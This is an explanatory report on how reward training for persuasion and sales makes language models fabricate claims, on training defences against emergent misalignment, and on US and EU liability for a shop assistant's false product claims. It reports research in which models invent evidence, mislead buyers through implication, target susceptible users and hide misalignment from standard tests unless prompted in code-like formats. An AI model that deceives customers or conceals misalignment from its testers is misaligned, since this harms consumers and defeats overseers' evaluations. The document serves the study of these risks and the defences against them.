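Training for persuasion had made Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models worse at recognising claims they had invented, so teaching them to recognise such claims seemed a promising remedy. The researchers kept rewarding persuasion but added a second exercise, in which the prosecutor had to label claims as true or false mid-trial. The claims included inventions, real evidence, real evidence with one detail altered, and accurate paraphrases, so that the model could not use length or style to tell which were true.

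Models trained to label fabrications became almost perfect at spotting them but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. The labeling exercise rewarded correct labels, while the persuasion exercise still rewarded the model for shifting the juror's view, whether or not it knew that its evidence was invented. Models trained with the penalty used fewer forbidden tactics but did not become significantly better at spotting fabrications.

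A business could buy a model that scores very well on fact-checking but still misleads customers. Fact-checking changes what the model tells shoppers only if the results affect the reward used in training.

### Scoring what the buyer believes

A checker that looks for false statements can miss a seller who misleads through hints and omissions. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measured the effect on the listener instead. One of their tasks was the house-selling test that Wei and colleagues later borrowed. A separate language model estimates what the buyer believes about each of the house's five features before and after the conversation. The measure is

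(distance from the truth afterwards − distance beforehand) ÷ number of messages from the seller

where the distance adds up the buyer's errors on all the features. If the house has no garage and the buyer's confidence in one rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the distance grows by 0.4, whether the seller lied or only implied it. Across four tasks, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive a conversation was, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

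The table shows results for the house task, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | Success at the task | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct, unchanged | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B Instruct, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Llama 8B, imitating filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, preference method rewarding success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
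| Llama 8B, preference method rewarding success and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning rewarding low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The last row gives the paper's main result, a 77.6 per cent reduction in deception compared with the unchanged Instruct model. Success fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues describe the drop as not significant. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because the model trained only for success also scored 0.40. The reward used for the last row ignored whether a sale was made, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a shop combined that reward with one for purchases.

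Training models to imitate filtered conversations halved the deception score with almost no downside, the best trade-off in the table. This training was not followed by training on a sales reward, whereas in the courtroom experiment later reward training eroded the benefit. Instructing models to be truthful was unreliable here too. With the instruction, Gemma's deception score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, but the larger Llama model's rose from 0.67 to 0.75.

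A shop could use this measure as a training penalty by tracking what simulated shoppers believe about grip, weight and waterproofing. The shop would need a list of the facts that matter to buyers, and its results would depend on how well the simulated shoppers' beliefs matched those of real shoppers.

### Defences built into the training service

Some defences need no knowledge of the customer's products, so a provider could apply them to every fine-tuning job. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several by training Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asking it unrelated questions.

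The researchers tested a drift penalty and three other methods. *Preventive steering* adds an internal pattern associated with evil behaviour while the model trains, so that training does less to build that pattern into the weights. *Inoculation prompting* tells the model during training that it is "an evil, malicious assistant", which ties the bad behaviour to an instruction that users will never give. The last method mixes in general examples of good answers, equal to 5 per cent of the customer's data. The researchers chose these examples either at random or by how much lower a probability a misaligned model assigned them than a well-behaved model did.

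To measure the drawbacks, they trained models on algebra with swapped operator meanings and used reinforcement fine-tuning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model school maths. The first column of results below shows the average result across the four harmful datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Correct answers, swapped algebra | Correct answers, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
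| None | 18.8% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| Drift penalty | 1.6% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Good examples, random | 2.2% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
| Good examples, selected | 1.0% | 36.1% | Not tested |

The drift penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra, because that task required it to behave very differently from its base model. The penalty did no harm when the model was trained to answer questions in Faroese, a language it barely knew, so ordinary customers might notice little. With preventive steering, reinforcement fine-tuning left the model worse at maths than before training (66.3 per cent). Selected examples gave the best overall results. They add about 5 per cent to the computing needed for each job, plus the one-off work of choosing them.

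This defence protects unrelated conversations but leaves the trained behaviour alone. Kaczér and colleagues counted that as an advantage, but it is a serious gap for a sales model. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to 52 per cent of medical questions with or without the selected examples. A shop's model might likewise behave well on other subjects but keep inventing facts about shoes. The drift penalty did reduce the trained behaviour, lowering the share of bad answers to medical questions to 36 per cent.

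Mixing in good examples can also hide misalignment from testers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard test questions. But when the instructions asked for answers laid out like code, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. Training on a further 10,000 good examples after the bad training did not remove the effect. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, because harmless instructions that resembled the training instruction could bring back the bad behaviour. A provider that mixes in good examples should therefore test the finished model with prompts like the customer's own.

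*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a more targeted way to limit drift, which discourages training from strengthening a small set of internal features linked to misalignment. The method cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent without hurting performance on the trained task, but the misalignment returned after prolonged training.

### Choosing an earlier version

Stopping training earlier requires no new data or change to the reward. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) saved copies of 12 open-weight models while training them on insecure code. Broad misalignment appeared in seven training runs. In five of them, an earlier copy had at least 90 per cent of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. In the other two, avoiding misalignment would have meant keeping only 75 or 87 per cent of the skill.

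This failed when the harm was close to the trained task. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on questions about safety and harm, and no copy avoided the misalignment while keeping 90 per cent of what it had learned. Deceptive selling probably resembles the medical case, because the false claims may be part of how the model sells. In the courtroom game, fabrications increased throughout training.

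OpenAI's *Checkpoints* and Microsoft's *List fine-tuning checkpoints* describe how customers can retrieve copies of a model saved during training. But after reinforcement fine-tuning on predicted sales, the most honest copy may already be gone, because OpenAI keeps only the three highest-scoring ones. Schreiber and Goldstein mistakenly believed that OpenAI's customers could not retrieve earlier copies, so they trained GPT-4o at 3 per cent of the default learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

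### What a provider could apply by default

Without any employee reading the customer's data, a provider could set a minimum drift penalty, lower the default learning rate, mix selected examples into the training data and keep more saved copies of the model. It could also start every sales fine-tuning job from a model already trained to sell fictional products honestly, though the courtroom results suggest that training on a sales reward would erode the benefit.

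Of these, a minimum drift penalty is the most direct check on false claims, and it is easy to add where the setting already exists, as on Amazon's SageMaker AI. The minimum would have to be well above 0.01, the value that failed to restrain Wei and colleagues' prosecutors. A customer could cancel it by multiplying every score by ten, except on services such as Bedrock that rescale the scores. A high minimum would limit honest improvements as well as dishonest ones, so a provider might allow exceptions for unusual tasks such as the swapped algebra.

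A penalty for false claims cannot work this way, because the checker needs the product facts. The provider could instead supply a ready-made checker as part of the grader and run it automatically on a catalogue the customer uploads. The provider's software would process the customer's product specifications and the sales pitches the model writes in training, but none of its employees would have to see either. The provider could update the checker as models found ways around it, and keep a second checker for the final test.

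## Who is liable under United States law

Suppose a shopper asks the running-shoe shop's assistant whether a trail shoe is waterproof. The assistant, which the shop has fine-tuned to increase sales, falsely replies that the shoe has a waterproof lining. She pays $160 for a pair worth $110 without the lining.

The buyer has good claims against the shop. Her claims against the provider are much weaker, because the provider sold her nothing and she lost only money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can sometimes hold a supplier responsible for deception by its customer, but usually only if the supplier knew or had reason to know of it.

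### The buyer's claims against the shop

The simplest claim is breach of warranty. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every state has adopted, a seller's factual statement about goods creates a warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller did not intend one. The buyer can normally recover the difference, here $50, between the shoes' value as described and their actual value. General praise, such as "the most comfortable shoe you'll ever wear", usually creates no warranty.

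Few people would sue over $50, but every state also has a law against deceptive trade practices that its attorney general can enforce. In most states buyers can sue under that law too, sometimes as a group. If 4,000 people each lost $50 on the nonexistent lining, their combined loss would be $200,000.

In Florida, a buyer must show a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and actual damages, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot. If the claim amounts to an accusation of fraud, a buyer in federal court must also specify the false statement, who made it, and when and where. A buyer who did not save the chat would probably have to rely on the shop's records for these details.

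### Deception without intent

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Consumers cannot sue under it themselves. According to Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, the FTC must show three things to prove deception:

- There was a representation, omission or practice.
- It was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably.
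- It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices.

The FTC does not have to prove intent, or that any particular person was deceived. The claim about the lining meets all three conditions. A reasonable shopper would believe a shop's answer about its own product, and waterproofing is a reason to buy a trail shoe. The shop would therefore have broken Section 5 even if it did not know what its assistant was telling people. It is unclear whether the providers' contractual bans on deception cover that case.

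The shop's knowledge matters more when the FTC seeks money. A first violation of Section 5 normally brings an order to stop, not a fine. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped the agency from going straight to federal court for refunds under its general power to seek injunctions. In a case like this one, the FTC would have to issue its own order and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A shop that did not know might have to correct its assistant without repaying anyone.

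### Supplying the means to deceive

The FTC can also pursue a company that never deals with consumers. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922), a manufacturer that had falsely labelled its clothing as wool argued that it had deceived nobody, because its retailers knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the manufacturer had given the retailers the means to defraud shoppers. Lawyers call this "means and instrumentalities" liability.

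The doctrine is easy to apply to a false label, which has no honest use, but harder to apply to a tool that can produce both true and false statements. The FTC took opposite positions on such a tool in 2024 and 2025, in a case about Rytr, an AI writing service.

### The Rytr case

Rytr sold more than 40 AI writing tools, including "Testimonial & Review", which wrote product reviews from a description, some keywords or just a product's name. A customer paying $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. The FTC alleged that these reviews contained "specific, often material details that have no relation to the user's input". The shoe assistant's made-up lining is the same kind of fault.

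On 25 September 2024 the FTC published a complaint against Rytr and a proposed settlement. It accused Rytr of supplying the means to deceive consumers, and of unfairly offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. On 16 December 2024 the FTC voted 3 to 2 to approve a final order barring Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating consumer reviews, or promoted for that purpose. In *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, the law firm Kelley Drye regarded the theory behind the case as a departure.

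Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two commissioners who dissented, objected that the complaint did not identify any published fake review. Ferguson pointed out that an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft and correct its mistakes. He argued that if possible misuse were enough for liability, the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too. He compared Rytr's tool to the video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell because it had substantial lawful uses, even though people could also use it to infringe copyright.

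Ferguson became chairman of the FTC after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). The vote was 2–0, and Rytr consented.

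The FTC reasoned in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5, and that an order without an underlying violation burdened innovation while protecting nobody. No court ruled on the case at either stage. Section 5 had not changed, so a future Commission could return to the 2024 position. State officials enforcing their own laws can also take a different view.

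### What Rytr means for a fine-tuning provider

When it set the order aside, the FTC kept the doctrine and described three situations in which it may apply.

| When a supplier may be liable | Earlier example | A fine-tuning provider |
|---|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | A manufacturer's deceptive list price, which retailers repeated to shoppers | Arguable, since the false claim comes from a model on the provider's servers |
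| It supplies something inherently deceptive | Punch boards made for illegal lotteries | Unlikely, since fine-tuning has many honest uses |
| It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5 | A clockmaker that knew a licensee was misusing its trademark and did nothing | Possible once the provider has evidence of the shop's false claims |

Under the first, a state or a future Commission could argue that a fine-tuned assistant differs from Rytr's tool because its words go straight to the shopper, whereas Rytr's customers could read and correct each draft before publishing it. But Rytr's software also wrote the text, and the FTC still found no allegation that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material.

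The third route is the most realistic, but it is unclear how much a provider must know. In Rytr's case, records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. The FTC decided this was not enough without an allegation that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were using the reviews to deceive people. By that standard, a file of sales conversations or a grader that predicts purchases would probably not be enough either, since many honest businesses could use them. Research showing that sales training can produce false claims would be evidence of a general risk, but not of what this shop's model was doing.

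Complaints about the shop's assistant, or a test in which it repeatedly invented features, would be much stronger evidence. A provider that kept running the model after seeing such evidence would resemble the clockmaker. This gives providers a reason not to test for deception, because a bad result could later prove what they knew. The "reason to know" standard reduces the advantage of staying ignorant, but the FTC has not explained by how much. Ferguson's dissent is inconsistent, because he first accepts that reason to know is enough and then concludes that the government must show that the supplier actually knew.

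An unfairness claim does not formally depend on what the provider knew. The FTC would have to show that offering fine-tuning on sales without a check for false claims causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The Rytr complaint failed this test partly because it contained no evidence of injury. Experiments with simulated shoppers would not provide that evidence, but records showing that 4,000 real buyers lost money would help.

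A provider is also responsible for what it tells its own customers. In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which it had accused of misleading consumers about what its AI service could do. Ferguson supported that case. A provider that falsely advertised its fine-tuned models as tested for deception could face a similar complaint, regardless of who was responsible for what the shop said.

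The FTC was investigating AI developers under the same law in late 2026. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The reported subjects of the investigation do not include fine-tuning, and a subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law.

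### Product liability and the kind of loss

Product liability makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products. Under strict product liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness or have a contract with the manufacturer. This would help the shopper, who has no contract with the provider and no way to find out what it knew.

The shopper would have difficulty bringing a product-liability claim because she has lost only money. Under the *economic-loss rule*, courts in most states do not allow such claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) when a product is merely worth less than the buyer paid, and leave those losses to contract and warranty law. The details vary by state, and her case is unusual because the shoes are not defective, only wrongly described. She would have to claim that the assistant was defective, and she never bought it. A court would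 still probably treat her $50 overpayment as a financial loss outside product liability.

The shopper could instead try to sue the provider for negligent misrepresentation. Many states allow this claim for financial loss when a business carelessly gives false information to people it expects will rely on that information. The provider would reply that it supplied a model to the shop and gave the shopper no information.

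If the assistant had falsely promised the runner grip on wet rock and she had slipped and broken her wrist, the economic-loss rule would not block her claim. Psychological injury falls between economic loss and physical injury. Courts compensate it more readily when it accompanies physical harm, and many states restrict claims for emotional distress alone. A user who became dependent on a chatbot trained for retention might therefore have a harder case to win than the runner, even if the user's harm was more serious.

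### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known American ruling on product liability for a chatbot came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. Setzer spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional and custom personalities. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a conversation with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

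On 21 May 2025 the court allowed most of her claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the court did not find that any company had caused the death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. The alleged design defects included the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks or a way to exclude indecent content. The court accepted that the conversations may have done the harm, but reasoned that the alleged defects had made those conversations possible.

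That reasoning could help the runner with the broken wrist, because using a grader that rewards sales and ignores accuracy is a design choice, even though the false promise of grip is expression. She could argue that the shop chose a defective reward and that the provider offered training without a check that would have exposed the problem. The companies would reply that she was injured only because she believed a sentence, and courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products.

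Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The court was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. This question matters less for the shoe shop, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight the ruling deserves. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats it as part of a wider change. The law professor Eric Goldman was more critical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, writing that the tragic facts and the judge's uncertainty about the technology had confused her analysis. Other courts have split over whether social media platforms are products.

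### The claim against Google as a supplier

Google's position is closest to a fine-tuning provider's. Google did not run the app, but Garcia alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google later supplied the computing power the app needed. The court allowed two claims based on Google's role as a supplier to proceed.

The first theory treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially took part in building the component into the finished product, and doing so made the product defective and caused the harm. Similar technology that Google had only made public would not have counted as a component, but Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.

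A provider such as OpenAI supplies the base model and changes its weights on its own computers, which looks like taking part in the integration. But the court contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case, in which a company that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn was not liable on this ground. A provider could argue that it did less than the seat designer, because it ran a standard process and the shop chose the reward.

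The second claim was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so ignoring warning signs is not enough. As evidence of knowledge, Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its own earlier model. Aiding and abetting also requires substantial assistance, which excludes routine services. In a 2023 terrorism case, the Supreme Court had found that Twitter's ordinary service to the public was insufficient. The court in Garcia's case distinguished Google's computing services because Google had allegedly tailored them to Character Technologies. Fine-tuning resembles both kinds of service, since customers order it through a standard menu but each receives a model that nobody else has.

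A customer's changes to a model may release the original supplier from liability. In Florida and many other states, strict liability applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. The developer of an open-weight model could argue that the customer's training was such a change. This argument is weaker for a provider that made the change itself. Many courts also hold manufacturers responsible for changes they could have foreseen.

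The court will probably not decide these questions in *Garcia*. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

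No American court appears to have decided whether a provider is liable for false claims made by a model it trained for a customer, whether rewarding a model for sales can be a design defect, or whether fine-tuning is a substantial change that shifts liability to the customer. Courts have also not settled whether Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content, covers text that a company's own model generates.

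### California's law on autonomous AI

If the shopper sued in California, neither company could defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars this defense for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. The shop used the assistant, and both the shop and the provider arguably modified it.

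The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow. It removes one defence and creates no new claim, so the shopper would still need a warranty, consumer-law or other claim. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The shop could point out that the provider never warned it about sales rewards, and the provider could reply that the shop chose the reward. Published experiments have shown such false claims, so a provider would find it harder to argue that they were unforeseeable.

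### The proposed AI LEAD Act

A federal bill would make the developer's position much riskier. Senators Richard Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue AI developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so a purely financial loss would not by itself rule out the shopper's claim.

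The Senate Judiciary Committee summary explains that the bill would treat a deployer (here the shop) as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification". This sounds as though fine-tuning would move liability to the customer, but the bill's definition points the other way. A change counts only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The developer did not authorise it or reasonably anticipate it when the product left the developer's control.
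- It changes the product's purpose, use, function or design from what the developer originally designed, tested or intended.

A developer that sells fine-tuning has authorised customers to change its model. If it also invites them to choose their own metric, it would struggle to argue that it could not have anticipated that a customer would reward the model for sales. The shop's training would therefore usually fail the first condition, leaving the developer exposed to liability. The developer could reply that it had authorised training but forbidden deception, and a court would have to decide whether the relevant change was the training or the deception.

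The shop might still count as a developer under the bill's general definition, which covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. The bill defines design to include selecting training data and fine-tuning. On a literal reading, both the shop and a host that trains another company's model could be developers even without a substantial modification. That would make the special rule for customers almost pointless for fine-tuning, so a court might prefer a narrower reading.

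Design would also include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a company could not avoid liability simply because it never meant its model to invent product features. For a defective-design claim, the shopper would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. She could cite the penalty that reduced forbidden tactics in Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment. The developer might answer that such a penalty requires product facts only the shop has.

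If both companies contributed to the harm, the bill would make each liable for the share its own conduct caused. The shop could have the claim against it dismissed if the developer was in the case and able to pay, and the shop had neither substantially modified the model nor intentionally misused it. If the court could not bring the developer into the case, or the developer was insolvent, the shop could be liable in its place. This would matter for open-weight models from foreign companies. The bill would also prohibit contract terms between developer and customer that unreasonably limit liability, which could make the liability caps in providers' standard contracts unenforceable.

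BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) shows no progress on the bill beyond committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a newer proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers. The shopper is a third party because she has no contract with the developer.

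### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

Congress could also remove some of the shopper's existing protection, because federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state law. Several recent proposals would do this for AI. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have temporarily overridden state laws.

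A draft Senate bill in September combined pre-emption of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senate talks had stalled two weeks later (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). After the November elections, Smith expected states' differing laws to remain for now but thought the new Congress might agree on a federal standard (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

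The effect on the shopper would depend on the wording. AB 316 is a law about AI, so a broad ban on state AI laws could remove it. Warranty law and the general bans on deceptive selling apply to every shop, whether an assistant or a human salesperson makes the false claim. A pre-emption law limited to AI rules would probably leave those laws in place, preserving her best claims against the shop. A federal duty of care could give her a new claim against the provider, but only if Congress let individuals enforce it and covered financial loss.

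## Who is liable under European Union law

Suppose the shoe shop is in Germany, and its assistant's false claim about a waterproof lining leads a shopper to pay €160 for trail shoes worth €110. European consumer law makes the shop liable for that claim even if nobody there knew about it, but the shopper has little chance of recovering the €50 difference from the fine-tuning provider. A runner who broke her wrist after a false promise of grip would have a better chance against the provider, because new product-liability rules let injured people claim from the makers of both defective products and defective components.

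Those rules are in a directive, which each member state has to write into its own law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is a regulation and binds companies directly.

### False claims by the shop

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans businesses from misleading consumers. A claim breaks the ban if it is false or likely to deceive the average consumer about something like a product's main features, and is likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Leaving out important information can also break the ban, so an assistant that never mentioned a shoe's poor grip could mislead shoppers even if everything it said was true.

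Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it hard for the shop to blame its model. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency had advertised hotels as exclusively its own, relying on contracts that the hotels then broke. The Court held that a misleading claim is unlawful even if the business took proper care. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company had given one customer a wrong date. The Court held that one wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if unintentional. A chatbot's false answer about a lining is very similar to the cable company's error.

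Authorities do not have to prove loss, intent or negligence to order a business to stop, and they can require it to show that its factual claims are accurate. Since 2022, member states have also had to give misled consumers remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. The shopper could seek her €50 through these remedies or under the ordinary sales rules on goods that do not match their description. If 4,000 people had made the same mistake, a consumer association could bring a joint action over their combined €200,000.

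The directive also covers practices that affect only an identifiable group of people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the business could reasonably foresee the effect, a court judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group, so a good average score across all users would not be a defence. Williams and colleagues found models targeting a few susceptible users, and this rule fits that behaviour.

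The provider is harder to hold liable because the directive regulates how businesses deal with consumers. Its definition of a trader includes anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf, and a consumer group could argue that this covers the provider because its servers write the sales pitches. The more natural reading is that the shop is selling shoes with a tool it has bought. The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided the point.

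### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. A system breaks the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
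- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The false claim about the lining probably meets the second and third conditions. The first is uncertain because nobody at the shop wanted the model to deceive. Under the Act's preamble, a company need not intend significant harm, and the ban covers effects as well as aims, but the technique itself must still be "purposefully" deceptive. A regulator could argue that training selected the false claims because they sold shoes. The shop could reply that some of them were simply errors, as some of the fabrications in the courtroom experiment seem to have been.

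The last condition, significant harm, is the main obstacle. Financial harm can count, but €50 is unlikely to be significant for one buyer. The text also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator might rely on the €200,000 total. The preamble excludes common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, if they comply with the law. The shop's false advertising would not qualify for that exclusion, but a regulator would still have to prove significant harm. The ban is more likely to apply to a companion chatbot that learned from a retention reward to encourage a user's self-destructive plans.

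A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires significant harm. A sales assistant that pushed expensive credit on people who mentioned debts could violate this ban. Microsoft's code of conduct uses very similar wording.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. For a shop with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum would be €140,000. The fine would not go to the shopper, and the Act gives her no right to compensation.

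It is also unclear whether the bans reach a fine-tuning provider, because they apply to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one part of a system, alongside others such as a user interface. A provider could argue that the shop built the system if the provider supplied only a fine-tuned model, but not if it sold a finished shopping assistant.

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the ban on manipulation unchanged and added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies have had to comply with the new bans since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary on an independent reference site.

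Unlike the ban on manipulation, the new bans prohibit a company from marketing a system if the sexual images they cover are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaned training data, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. A similar test for deceptive selling would put much more pressure on providers, because published experiments have made false claims a foreseeable result of some training rewards. The legislators confined the test to sexual imagery, where the harm is far graver and the output easier to recognise. Even there, it covers only results that a user can get without significant technical modification, and a developer could argue that a customer's fine-tuning is such a modification.

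Under the amendments, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems when the same company or group makes both the system and its underlying model, with some exceptions. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities would normally supervise the shop's assistant, while the Commission supervises the developer's general-purpose model. An investigation into why the assistant lied could therefore need both. The authorities began enforcing much of the Act only on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

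### Duties along the supply chain

Under the AI Act, a company is a "provider" if it develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The shop can therefore be the provider of its assistant, while OpenAI is the provider of the model inside it.

The Act's strictest supply-chain duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. A customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes over the legal role of provider. The July amendments specify how the original provider must help. Where relevant, it must hand over technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give the customer access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

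A company that supplies a model, tools or services for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the supplier will give. This applies to fine-tuning services. If a bank trained a credit-assessment model through such a service, with loan renewals as the reward, it could use the agreement to demand test results and warnings about that reward.

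The shoe shop would get none of this help, because selling shoes is not a high-risk use. The bank would have to wait for it, because the amendments postponed the main high-risk duties for uses such as credit assessment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the amendments postponed these duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The duties for general-purpose models apply to the shop's supplier. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to give businesses that build on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. Many open-weight models are exempt. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the 2026 package did not suspend these duties. However, they concern the model that the developer releases, and the Act does not specifically require a warning about how training on a customer's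 reward might change it.

The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. The disclosure may make some shoppers more cautious, but it does not prevent an assistant from claiming that a product has a lining when it does not.

### The one-third rule

A business that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one and take on its own duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the business's training uses more than a third of the computing operations that went into the original model.

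Fine-tuning comes nowhere near that line. If a developer used 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the line is

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A standard estimate for training is six operations per parameter per token, of which two produce the model's predictions and four work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

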